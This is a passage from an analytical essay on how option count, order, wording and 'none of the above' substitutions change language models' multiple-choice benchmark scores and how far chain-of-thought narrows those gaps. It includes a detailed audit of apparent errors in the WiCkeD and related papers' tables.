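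|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.3 points | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.0 | +1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −12.0 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 7B | −21.7 | −5.0 |

GPT-4o calculated the answer and found it on the longer list without trouble. GPT-3.5 reasoned almost as well with eleven options as with five, but it chose the right option much less often with eleven. For weaker models, part of the loss from extra options comes after the reasoning, when the model matches its result to an option. On a set of deduction puzzles, GPT-4o's choices scored 3 points lower with eleven options, although its reasoning scored 4 points higher.

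Song and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024. The results suggest that extra options only slightly lower a strong model's accuracy once it has worked out the answer, but because the tests had no direct-answer condition, they can't show how much CoT reduced that loss.

The quality of the distractors matters as well as their number. *MORABLES* (2025), a test that asks for the moral of a fable, compared eight options with five. GPT-4o scored 71.7 percent with eight and 73.1 with five, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 63.1 and 63.9. The differences are small partly because the researchers removed only distractors that the model had never chosen.

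Training also affects how well models handle different numbers of options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on questions with different numbers of options. The models generally did best when the test had about as many options as the training questions. Some of the loss on a ten-option test may therefore come from an unfamiliar format, which has little to do with reasoning.

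New distractors can also spoil a question. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) tests a model on the same 981 questions with five options and with ten. The model got 93.7 percent right with five options and 83.1 percent with ten, a gap of 10.6 points (95 percent interval about 8.5 to 12.7). It missed 115 questions with ten options that it got right with five, and the reverse happened on 11. On 102 of those 115 questions, it chose one of the added options, which the test's makers had borrowed from elsewhere. They also shuffled the options, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the larger number.

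A borrowed option may happen to be right. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal, for example, an option from a chemistry question also fits. The results suggest that something like this happened. *Turkish MMLU Pro* uses a rule to flag about a quarter of its questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.6 percent on those and 88.0 percent on the rest. On the five-option test, where the same rule also flags about a quarter, the model scored 92.5 percent on the flagged questions and 93.7 percent on the rest. A loss that appears mainly in one group of questions, and only after someone adds options, may well be a fault in the test, and CoT can't fix a question that has two right answers.

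### New order, new wording

Changing the order of the options can also lower accuracy. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models got their highest MMLU-Pro scores when the options were in their original order, and that even small changes in the answer's position lowered scores substantially. *ABCD* attributes this to a bias toward certain positions, but memorizing the published test would produce the same result.

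Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings of the prompt. Scores typically varied by 4 to 5 percentage points on MMLU, and by up to 11. On MMLU-Pro they typically varied by about 2 points, and by up to 3.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller variation to MMLU-Pro being a better test, but they give a single range for each test and don't separate direct answers from CoT, so we can't tell how much CoT contributed.

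Song and colleagues varied both the answer wording and whether the model worked through the problem first, in a small experiment with GPT-3.5 on true-or-false versions of the 300 GSM8K problems. Each prompt proposed the correct answer and asked whether it was right. One version required a reply of "True" or "False", and the other "Yes" or "No". Models tended to answer before doing the calculation, so another pair of prompts told GPT-3.5 to solve the problem first.

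| Prompt | "True or False" | "Yes or No" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 75.7 | 49.0 | 26.7 |
| Question, with "solve first" | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |

Telling the model to solve the problem first removed almost the whole gap by raising the lower score. GPT-3.5 seems to lean towards "No" when it answers before working anything out, but the lean has little effect once it has a result to compare with the proposed answer. When the prompt put the proposed answer as a statement instead of a question, the "Yes or No" version was 15 points worse without the instruction and 5 points better with it. This is one old model on easy arithmetic, with two possible replies instead of four or ten, but it's a good example of written working closing a gap unrelated to the difficulty of the problem.

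### Which parts of the written working matter

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested part of the assumption that CoT works because each step leads to the next by scrambling the steps. One model wrote a complete solution to a question. The researchers then placed that text in the context of the same model or a second one, as if that model had written it, and asked for the final answer. Because the text was fixed, they could rearrange it and see how accuracy changed.

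The study used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 1,500 trials in each condition. These are the MMLU-Pro results for the pairing that serves as its main example.

| Text given to the answering model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Whole sentences in random order | 83.5% |
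| Original solution | 84.2% |

Shuffling the sentences cost less than a point. Even a random heap of words gave 57 percent of the total gain, and blocks of three words gave 83 percent. Wang and Wei use a stricter measure, which asks how much of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences a block size recovers:

recovery = (accuracy with blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) ÷ (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words)

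For three-word blocks, this is (78.3 − 69.6) ÷ (83.5 − 69.6), or 63 percent. All eight pairings reached at least half on MMLU-Pro with blocks of two or three words. Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit of a finished solution comes mainly from its words and from which words are close together.

Several tests suggest that the answering model does not simply copy the answer. Removing sentences that state the answer made little or no difference, and removing words that also appear in the correct option caused only a small drop. When those words were replaced with words from a wrong option, the model chose that option only 6 to 8 percent of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the text has to be a solution, not just relevant reading.

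The first model wrote its solution in the normal order, so each step could draw on the ones before it, and the researchers shuffled the text only afterwards. The results therefore don't show that a model could reason just as well in a random order. In the question about the whole numbers from 25 to 100, a shuffled solution still contains fragments such as "is 75" and "add one", which can help a reader find the answer. This experiment tests reading a solution, whereas the GSM8K experiment by Sprague and colleagues tests producing one, so the two results are compatible.

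Harder mathematics also needs longer fragments. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult problems without answer options, half of the pairings needed blocks of five words to reach the halfway mark. In one of those pairings, three-word blocks gave 43.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.7 percent for the original solution.

The experiment undermines the common inference that a model followed an argument to its answer if showing its working raises its accuracy. A model that scores 50 percent without its working and 84 percent with it can get most of that improvement from text that no longer contains an argument.

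Wang and Wei's figures also update the 2024 finding that CoT helps little outside mathematics and logic. In their highest-scoring pairing, the written solution raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 62.9 to 85.2 percent. On MedQA, which has little calculation, accuracy rose from 86.4 to 93.1 percent, removing about half the mistakes. This gain is much larger than 2024 models got on questions without an equals sign. The comparison is rough because a different model wrote the solution in some pairings, and developers' training methods may have made newer models worse at answering without one.

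### How much room MMLU-Pro leaves

When Wang and colleagues published the test in 2024, GPT-4o had the best score, 72.6 percent. By May 2026, Wang and Wei had reached 85.2 percent, give or take 1.8 points, with openly available models on a sample of the questions. The best closed models probably score higher, so the best models are probably at most about 15 points short of a perfect score.

Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes with CoT attributed 39 percent to faulty reasoning, 12 percent to miscalculation and 35 percent to missing knowledge. Writing out more steps might fix the first two kinds of error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. They blamed the answer key in only 2 percent of cases, or two or three questions.

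That may be too low. One of the published examples concerns a used car worth $1,650. The buyer pays $50 down and then $1,840 in monthly instalments over two years, and the task is to find the annual interest rate. GPT-4o chose 15.2 percent, and the experts attributed the mistake to a lack of financial knowledge because it had not subtracted the down payment. The listed answer is 14.4 percent, which comes from a textbook approximation. An exact calculation gives a monthly rate of 1.15 percent, or 13.8 percent a year, and the closest option is 13.3 percent. A model that calculated the rate correctly could therefore be marked wrong with ten options, though the approximation might not have mattered with four widely spaced ones.

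## "None of the above" in place of a random option: the WiCkeD experiment

MMLU-Pro changes both the questions and the number of options, so either could cause a drop in score. WiCkeD, short for "wild-card distractor", keeps the question and the number of options but replaces one option with "none of the above" (NOTA). Detailed results from Elhady and colleagues, who devised WiCkeD, suggest that CoT recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that models lose on the altered tests, and perhaps nearly half, though mistakes in the published tables make the exact share uncertain. Elhady and colleagues themselves concluded that CoT does not reduce this loss.

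### How WiCkeD alters a question

The procedure for each question is short.

1. Check whether it is a single-best-answer question. If so, copy it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, pick one option at random, with the same chance for each.
3. Delete that option and add NOTA at the end of the list.
4. If the deleted option was the key, make NOTA the new key. If it was a distractor, keep the old key.

Here is what can happen to the question about how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100.

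| Version | A | B | C | D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 76 | 22 | 23 | B |
| Key removed | 75 | 22 | 23 | NOTA | D |
| Distractor removed | 75 | 76 | 23 | NOTA | B |

Elhady and colleagues replace an option because "None of the above" (NOTA) would never be correct if they added it to a complete list. In their versions NOTA always comes last, so a model that tends to avoid the last letter will also tend to avoid NOTA. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports a nearly identical experiment using chain of thought (CoT) on newer models, including reasoning models. In that experiment, the options were shuffled and the new one was worded "No other option is correct".

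### Finding the questions to leave alone

WiCkeD copies questions like the one about the unborn vertebrate unchanged, because without "a fetus" the best answer would be "an embryo", not "none of the above". Including these unchanged questions keeps the test the same length but makes the average loss in accuracy smaller.

To find them, Elhady and colleagues sampled 4,000 questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge). They labelled 1,000 by hand and used GPT-4o-mini to label the other 3,000. Running GPT-4o-mini on every question would have been slow and expensive, so they used its labels to train a classifier based on BERT, a much smaller and older language model.

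On the hand-labelled questions, the classifier found 98.9 percent of the single-best-answer questions (its recall), and 95.1 percent of the questions it flagged were of that kind (its precision). Elhady's download page for the classifier, *Single Best Answer question classifier* by ahmedselhady, gives slightly lower figures of 97 and 93 percent. The precision may be lower still, because the classifier flagged 19.6 percent of the MMLU sample, but the true share was 17.3 percent according to the human labels, so at most 88 percent of its MMLU flags can be right. Wrong flags do little harm, because a wrongly flagged question stays in its original form.

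A missed question matters more because it may end up with a wrong answer key. Elhady and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of WiCkeD questions have this fault, but their recall figure implies far fewer. Single-best-answer questions make up 17.3 percent of MMLU. The classifier misses 1.1 percent of them, and only a quarter of those missed have their correct option replaced, which comes to about one MMLU question in 2,000.

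The classifier may do worse on tests that nobody checked it on, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One worked example in the ARC prompt asks which human activity will help decrease air pollution. The options are burning crops, driving a hybrid car, burning household garbage and "none of the above". The prompt gives "none of the above" as the answer, though many sensible solvers would choose the hybrid car.

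### The models and the two ways of answering

Elhady and colleagues tested 18 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The other two were small Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

For direct answering, each prompt contained five worked examples, and answers were scored using the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. All 18 models were evaluated this way on six tests: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA.

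For CoT, the prompt contained no worked examples, and the models could write up to 4,096 tokens. The 14 smaller models took the three MMLU tests this way, but the researchers lacked the computing power to run the four largest. The conference version of the paper adds CoT results on GPQA, and on the MMLU tests for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, but it has no direct-answer results to compare them with. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

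### How much direct answering loses

When the models answered directly, their average score over the six tests fell about 12 points, from 70.8 to 58.5 percent. Losses ranged from 7.3 points for the R1-distilled Qwen 7B to 19.7 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B.

Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. Instruction-tuned models lost an average of 13.2 points in the smallest size group and 12.9 in the largest. For base models, the losses were 11.5 and 10.9 points, respectively. But some rankings changed a lot. The base Qwen2.5 7B, for example, was 2 points behind the base Llama 3.1 70B on the original tests and 12 points behind on the WiCkeD versions.

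The loss was largest on ARC-Challenge, at 16.1 points, and smallest on MMLU-Pro, at 6.2. Much of that difference arises because NOTA is the correct answer to about 24 percent of the altered ARC questions but only 8 or 9 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions.

Some losses are too big to come only from questions where "None of the above" replaced the correct answer. Those questions can lower a model's score by at most about 20 points on MMLU, and the base Qwen2.5 7B lost 25.7. On MMLU-Pro the limit is about 9 points, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B lost 14.1. Unless these scores are misprints, both models also did worse on questions that kept the correct answer. Choosing "None of the above" too often would have that effect.

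### The headline result for CoT

In the main comparison, the average gap fell slightly, from 5.6 points to 5.2, but the change varied widely by type of model. The gap grew from 6.7 points to 8.2 for base models, and fell from 5.0 to 3.3 for instruction-tuned models and from 4.2 to 2.3 for the R1-distilled ones.

The two versions of Qwen2.5 7B differ most. With CoT, the base version's gap rose from 6.9 points to 14.6, while the instruction-tuned version's fell from 5.3 to 1.7.

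Elhady and colleagues suggest that the models with small CoT gaps reason better. They compared each model's CoT answers on the original and altered questions. Instruction-tuned models were less likely than base models to abandon a correct answer, and they sometimes corrected a mistake they had made on the original. This pattern could come from better reasoning or from a better grasp of the task, since the CoT prompt gave base models no example of a finished answer.

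### Checking the headline against the detailed scores

The main comparison presents both columns as combined results for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux, but the direct column doesn't match the average of the three separate scores in the paper's appendix. The mismatch is clear in the WiCkeD scores of the R1-distilled Llama 8B.

| Way of answering | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | Average of the three | Headline table |
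|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.6 | 30.5 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| CoT | 84.6 | 76.1 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 80.1 |

The headline CoT score is close to the three-test average, but the headline direct score is close to the score on MMLU-Pro alone. The same is true of most of the other models. For nine of the 14, the headline direct score is within a point of the MMLU-Pro score in the appendix. The average direct gap is 5.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.6 in the headline results.

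The headline seems to compare a direct gap on MMLU-Pro with a CoT gap on all three tests. This understates how much CoT helped, because NOTA is rarely correct on MMLU-Pro. The appendix scores for the same three tests in both conditions show larger gaps and a clearer improvement.

| Type of model | Headline direct gap | Headline CoT gap | Recalculated direct gap | Recalculated CoT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
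| Base (6 models) | 6.7 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| Instruction-tuned (6) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| R1-distilled (2) | 4.2 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| All 14 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 7.5 |

On these figures, CoT closes 24 percent of the gap, compared with 7 percent in the headline figures, and it no longer widens the gap for base models. CoT narrows the gap on each test, from 12.4 points to 8.7 on MMLU, from 5.7 to 4.7 on MMLU-Pro and from 11.4 to 9.0 on MMLU-Redux.

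The six-test results support the larger direct gap. The 14 smaller models lost an average of 12.3 points across the six tests. If they had lost only 5.6 points on the three MMLU tests, they would have had to lose 19 on the other three, but the appendix shows a loss of 13.1 on those. The appendix uses one random choice of deleted options, while the main results average over five, but the five versions typically differ by only a point or two.

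The recalculation also reduces CoT's gain on the altered tests from the 14.4 points implied by the headline table to a like-for-like 7.4, from 49.8 to 57.2 percent. Scores on the original tests rose by 5.0 points, from 59.6 to 64.6 percent. The gap between the original and altered tests therefore shrank by 24 percent, from 9.8 points to 7.4. CoT removed 12 percent of the mistakes on the original tests, and the gap would have shrunk by only 12 percent if CoT had removed the same share on the altered tests. Measured in log-odds, the gap between the average scores shrank by 21 percent.

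Much of the rise in scores comes from the two R1-distilled models, which do poorly when they have to answer immediately. For the other 12 models, CoT raised the average from 61.8 to 62.2 percent on the original tests and from 51.3 to 53.9 percent on the altered ones, so the gap between the two versions fell from 10.5 points to 8.3.

### Scores that appear twice

Many of the CoT scores in the appendix are identical to the direct scores for the same model and test, including 17 of the 24 for the four Qwen2.5 models. All six scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B are the same in both conditions, to a tenth of a point. Two ways of answering thousands of questions would almost never produce so many identical scores by chance, so someone probably copied figures from one table to the other.

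Across all 14 models, 30 of the 84 scores are repeats. There is a stranger error in the results for Mistral's base and instruction-tuned versions, where each version's CoT scores on the three original tests are the other version's direct scores.

Using a copied pair of scores for both direct and CoT prompting hides any change in the gap. For example, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B has a gap of 13.2 points under both methods in the appendix, but its CoT gap in the headline table is 1.7. Leaving out the suspect models, or using their CoT figures from the headline table instead, gives a range of estimates.

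| Scores used | Direct gap | CoT gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline table | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7% |
| Appendix, all 14 models | 9.8 | 7.5 | 24% |
| Appendix, without the four Qwen2.5 models | 9.1 | 5.8 | 36% |
| Appendix, the four models with no repeated scores | 6.2 | 3.4 | 45% |
| Direct from the appendix, CoT from the headline | 9.8 | 5.2 | 47% |

The last row would be the best estimate if the direct column were the only problem with the headline result. The row above it depends heavily on the R1-distilled models, which make up half of that group. For the other half, the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 6.2 points to 4.7, a 25 percent reduction.

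All of this is inferred from published averages. The models' individual answers would settle it, but Elhady and colleagues' public code repository shows results only as images. There was no correction notice in the repository in June 2026, or in the conference's record of the paper in February.

A gap remains under CoT in every row, which is good evidence that a missing answer still affected these models when they used CoT. The claim that CoT made no difference is poorly supported, because it depends on the one comparison that seems to mix different tests.

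### GPQA and the closed models

On GPQA, the 14 open models averaged 31.9 percent on the original questions and 24.5 percent on the WiCkeD version, both with CoT. Blind guessing gives 25 percent, so the change erased their small advantage over it. The R1-distilled models lost about 7.5 points, as much as the others, although they had lost only 2.2 on the MMLU tests. They may have hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, because that is short for a reasoning model on a hard science question.

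The closed models also lost accuracy with CoT, but two errors affect their results. First, the main table lists their scores on the original tests as WiCkeD scores. The actual WiCkeD averages, given in the appendix, are 4 to 8 points lower.

One of the tables also swaps the names of the two OpenAI models. The main table lists a loss of 3.9 points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for GPT-4o-mini, and the appendix reverses them. The error is probably in the appendix, which lists MMLU scores of 89.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 81.3 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024), the announcement of the smaller model, reports 82.0 percent for it on that test, and Wang and colleagues measured 88.7 for GPT-4o.

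With the names corrected, the results for the closed models are as follows.

| Model, with CoT | Original | WiCkeD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 77.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 80.3 | 72.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6 | 66.5 | 8.1 |

GPT-4o lost 5.6 points on MMLU. That loss looks small because most questions kept their original correct answer. If the loss came entirely from the 20 percent of questions where "None of the above" was correct, GPT-4o's accuracy on those questions fell by about 28 points.

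Gemini lost 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, more than it could have lost on just the questions whose right answer had been replaced. Even a fairly strong model using CoT therefore seems to have made new mistakes on questions that still listed the right answer.

Under the corrected names, GPT-4o scored 70.5 percent on the original MMLU-Pro, while the R1-distilled Llama 8B, a far smaller model, scored 75.1 percent. This is surprising enough to cast some doubt on the R1-distilled results, which show the largest benefit from CoT.

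### Worked examples in only one condition

Even with perfect tables, the experiment would not isolate the effect of CoT, because only the direct prompts had worked examples. If NOTA is the correct answer as often in the examples as in the test questions, about two-thirds of the direct prompts for MMLU would include at least one example with NOTA as the answer, but only a little over a third of those for MMLU-Pro would.

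If these examples helped models choose NOTA when the key was missing, the recalculated figures understate the benefit of CoT. But the examples may also have made some models choose NOTA too often, since it is the answer to two of the three examples in the published ARC prompt. Overusing NOTA would widen the gap for direct answers and explain why some models lost more points than there were questions with a missing key. In that case, part of the improvement under CoT could come from removing the examples. Testing direct answers without examples would separate the effect of CoT from the effect of removing them.

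## "None of the above" as the right answer every time

WiCkeD removes the right answer from only a minority of its questions. Tam and colleagues removed it from every question, replaced it with NOTA and told 28 models to think step by step. Average accuracy fell from 73.8 percent to 35.0 percent. So a large gap remains even with CoT, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025, though a good part of it seems to come from models avoiding NOTA, which training can change.

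### Which questions can lose their answer

Tam and colleagues wrote rules to exclude questions like the one about the unborn vertebrate, where "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer once "a fetus" is removed. A suitable question has one exact, checkable answer, and its options don't form a sequence in which the next one becomes the natural choice when the right one is removed. GPT-4o applied the rules to MMLU's 14,042 test questions using five worked examples, and people checked a small sample from each subject. On average, 60 percent of a subject's questions passed, ranging from 73 percent in science and mathematics to 50 percent in the social sciences.

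On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 72.4 percent of the time. Tam and colleagues call this reliable and give a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement after discounting the matches expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can't be higher than the observed agreement, so the value of 0.82 must be a mistake. If the people and GPT-4o each accepted 60 percent of the questions, they would agree 52 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.4, which is mediocre.

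The appendix contains some wrong labels. One question labelled suitable asks which of Canada, Russia, Iran and Japan emitted the most carbon dioxide in 2017. If NOTA replaces Russia, one of the other three is still the largest emitter listed, so NOTA is wrong. Faults like this inflate the gap, and they may be common in medical questions too. When Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 altered MedQA questions, NOTA was the right answer to only 68.

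### The three conditions

Tam and colleagues tested each model on the original questions, then with NOTA replacing a random wrong option, and with NOTA replacing the correct one. NOTA took the position of the option it replaced, so a bias against the last option can't explain the results, though it might explain those in WiCkeD.

| Model | Original | NOTA as distractor | NOTA as key | Gap with NOTA as key |
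|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 67.4 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 65.7 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9 | 80.8 | 60.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 86.2 | 59.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.1 | 85.5 | 53.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 82.8 | 48.7 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4 | 82.3 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0 | 82.1 | 38.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.2 | 74.5 | 38.5 | 41.7 |
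| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 76.0 | 20.6 | 59.6 |

Tam and colleagues describe a consistent drop of 30 to 50 percent. In percentage points, the drops range from 16 to 60, and eight of the 28 models fall outside the 30-to-50 range. Some of the smallest drops come from models that scored low on the original questions. The only reasoning model in the study, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 25.0 percent on those questions, possibly because the 1,024-token limit cut off its reasoning.

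Larger models don't necessarily have a smaller gap. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the score when "none of the above" is always the right answer rises from 27.1 to 53.1 percent. The score on the original test rises more, so the gap grows from 35.5 to 40.0 points.

In the last two rows of the table, Gemma 2 9B and Claude 3 Haiku have the same original score but are 18 points apart when NOTA is the key. Claude 3 Haiku does slightly better when NOTA is a distractor, as we'd expect of a model that rarely picks it. The two models seem to differ much more in their tendency to choose NOTA than in their knowledge.

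Reluctance to pick NOTA doesn't fully explain the drop, because the average model also lost 6.4 points when NOTA was a distractor. A model that never picked NOTA would lose nothing in that case.

These averages fit the WiCkeD results reasonably well. With WiCkeD's share of altered MMLU questions, a loss of 38.8 points on NOTA-keyed questions and 6.4 on the rest would produce an overall gap of about 11.6 points. The recalculated gap for WiCkeD's MMLU questions under CoT was 8.7 points, with a different set of models. Most of the difference between the two experiments' results arises because "none of the above" is the right answer to only some of WiCkeD's questions.

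### How much of the gap CoT removed

Tam and colleagues used their direct-answer prompt only to measure a model's confidence, so they have no direct-answer scores for the three conditions. Like the study by Bedi and colleagues, theirs shows that a gap remains with CoT but not how much of it CoT removed.

Two studies from 2026 tested models with and without CoT. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option with "none of the above" (NOTA) in questions about videos and tested two small models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

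| Model | Original, direct | Original, CoT | NOTA-keyed, direct | NOTA-keyed, CoT | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 48.2 | 68% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65.3 | 63.1 | 13.6 | 25.7 | 28% |

For both models, CoT raised the score on the altered questions and lowered it on the originals, so the gap shrinks on any scale that preserves the order of scores. But the CoT prompt told the models to check each option against the video, which is what they need to do when the correct answer is missing. A plain instruction to think step by step might have helped less.

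The results in medicine are weaker. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on three sets of medical questions with three distractors each. CoT raised average accuracy when "none of the above" was correct by 8.5 points on MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams), 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on a set of real cases from a medical journal. It changed accuracy on the original questions by 0.6, 0.7 and −2.0 points, so the gap narrowed by about 8, 3 and 4 points. On the journal cases, nearly half of the narrowing came from lower scores on the original questions.

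Guo and colleagues don't describe any check that "none of the above" was really the right answer. Every journal case asks what the doctor should do next, so removing the original correct answer often leaves a defensible second-best one. CoT can't and shouldn't close the part of the gap that comes from marking those second-best answers wrong.

### Why mathematics loses less

Tam and colleagues report that models' scores dropped least in college mathematics and most in business ethics. The text of their March 2025 preprint gives drops of 18.0 and 66.3 percent, but its abstract gives 14.6 and 48.1 percent. The version published in July uses the abstract's figures throughout.

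| Subject | Drop in preprint | Drop in published version |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| High school mathematics | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| Elementary mathematics | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| Virology | 55.1 | 28.6 |
| Business ethics | 66.3 | 48.1 |

The drops average about 42 across all subjects in the preprint and 34 in the published version, and neither version explains the change. The overall loss was 38.8 points, or 53 percent of the original score, so these "percentages" are probably points. Both versions place mathematics near one end of the range and business ethics at the other, but the figure for a subject like virology differs so much between them that it is of little use.

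The proposed explanation is that a solver can more easily notice that the right answer is missing if it works out the answer before comparing the options. In the counting question, a solver who works out 76 first can see that it isn't listed. Business ethics questions rarely have a result to work out first, so the solver compares the options with each other, and one always comes out best even if all are wrong. CoT should help with the calculation, but in the ethics question it may only produce a longer comparison of the wrong options.

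Tam and colleagues give an example of the second kind of failure. A question asks which of four substances are steroid-based, and the answer is testosterone and progesterone. GPT-4o answered correctly that DNA isn't steroid-based when asked about it separately. But when "none of the above" replaced the correct combination, it chose the option that adds DNA to the two correct substances.

The subject figures only partly support this explanation. Elementary mathematics lost about 31 points in both versions, twice the published loss for college mathematics, although its answers are just as easy to calculate before looking at the options. Models probably start with higher scores on elementary questions and so can lose more points, which would also make college mathematics look more robust than it is. Tam and colleagues don't give original scores by subject, so we can't check this.

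Bad questions may also contribute. Business ethics is among the ten subjects with the smallest share of suitable questions. Five of the six subjects with the largest losses are also among those ten in the preprint, but only two are in the published version. Where the rules are hard to apply, more questions with a defensible second-best answer were probably included by mistake.

### Close options make a missing answer harder to notice

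If models compare options, they should find NOTA easily when the other options are absurd and with difficulty when they're close to correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested this with lists in which every choice except NOTA was wrong. When the wrong choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, models chose NOTA on 93 to 100 percent of the lists. When the wrong choices were the question's own distractors, they chose it on 79 to 88 percent of lists from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts, and on only 7 to 37 percent of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. The models were able to choose NOTA, but they often chose a plausible wrong option instead.

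The video questions show a similar pattern. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that the distractors were closer in meaning to the removed answer on questions about timing than on other questions. Qwen3-VL answered 80.0 percent of the original time-perception questions correctly, compared with 67.0 percent of the original questions overall. When NOTA was the correct answer, it chose NOTA on only 9.1 percent of the time-perception questions, compared with 17.4 percent overall. The percentages suggest that this group has only about 55 questions, but the difference between 80 and 9 percent is too large to be due to chance.

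Knowledge does matter, since models in the same study chose NOTA more often on questions they had originally got right. But they still missed it on most of those questions. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, which used only questions on which a model's answers had been stable, every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also missed NOTA most of the time.

Close distractors can't explain the errors in another test by Tam and colleagues. Models sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, with an extra category, "other", for 500 remarks unrelated to banking. Gemini 2.0 Flash put 96.4 percent of the unrelated remarks in "other" and GPT-4o mini 85.2 percent, far above their NOTA-keyed scores on MMLU. Gemma 2 27B put only 6.2 percent there, although it sorted 62.1 percent of the real banking messages correctly. A model that can recognize a request about a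 lost card can presumably tell that small talk isn't one, so Gemma seems to avoid the "other" category whatever the content.

### Different words for the same option

A solver who has worked out that none of the other options is right should choose "none of the above" however the test words it. Tam and colleagues tested four wordings on three models.

| Wording of the correct option | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
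|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4 | 22.4 | 37.6 |
| No valid options | 21.6 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| None options are correct | 25.6 | 35.8 | 49.4 |
| None of the above | 32.3 | 31.7 | 47.6 |

Llama's score more than doubles from the worst wording to the best. All three models score lowest with "Answer not found", perhaps because it looks more like an error message than an answer. On average, they score about as well with the usual phrase as with any other, so an odd choice of words doesn't explain the main result. The Gemini column may belong to another model. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 50.2 percent with the usual phrase, but the smaller Flash-8B scored 32.8.

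In Guo and colleagues' test on the journal cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" just over half the time when it was correct, "I don't know" 25 percent of the time and "I need assistance" 20 percent. They conclude that models tend to choose options that sound more authoritative. A simpler explanation is that the phrases aren't equivalent. "I don't know" is a poor description of having confidently ruled out every other option.

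### Reluctance or inability

A test where "none of the above" (NOTA) is always the right answer can't separate a model's willingness to choose NOTA from its ability to tell when NOTA is right. The test also needs questions where another option is correct, to count how often the model chooses NOTA wrongly. A model that only becomes more willing to choose NOTA will miss it less often when it is right but choose it more often when it is wrong, while a model that gets better at telling the two situations apart can make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

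Eltahir and colleagues measured both mistakes in September 2026, using questions about long passages. They removed the correct answer from 40% of the questions and included "none of these" as an option in every question. The models answered directly.

| Model | Picks a wrong option when the key is gone | Picks "none" when the key is present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0% | 27.0% |
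| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.3% | 14.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Flash-Lite differ mainly in how readily they choose "none", since each makes fewer mistakes of one kind, either choosing it wrongly or failing to choose it, but more of the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash makes fewer of both mistakes than 3.6 Flash, so it is better at distinguishing questions that have a correct option from those that don't. It errs more often by choosing "none" wrongly than by failing to choose it, the reverse of the pattern in Tam and colleagues' older models. These questions differ from theirs and come with a passage to check against. Still, without CoT, a model chose "none" nine times in ten when the answer was missing, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability of language models to reject every option.

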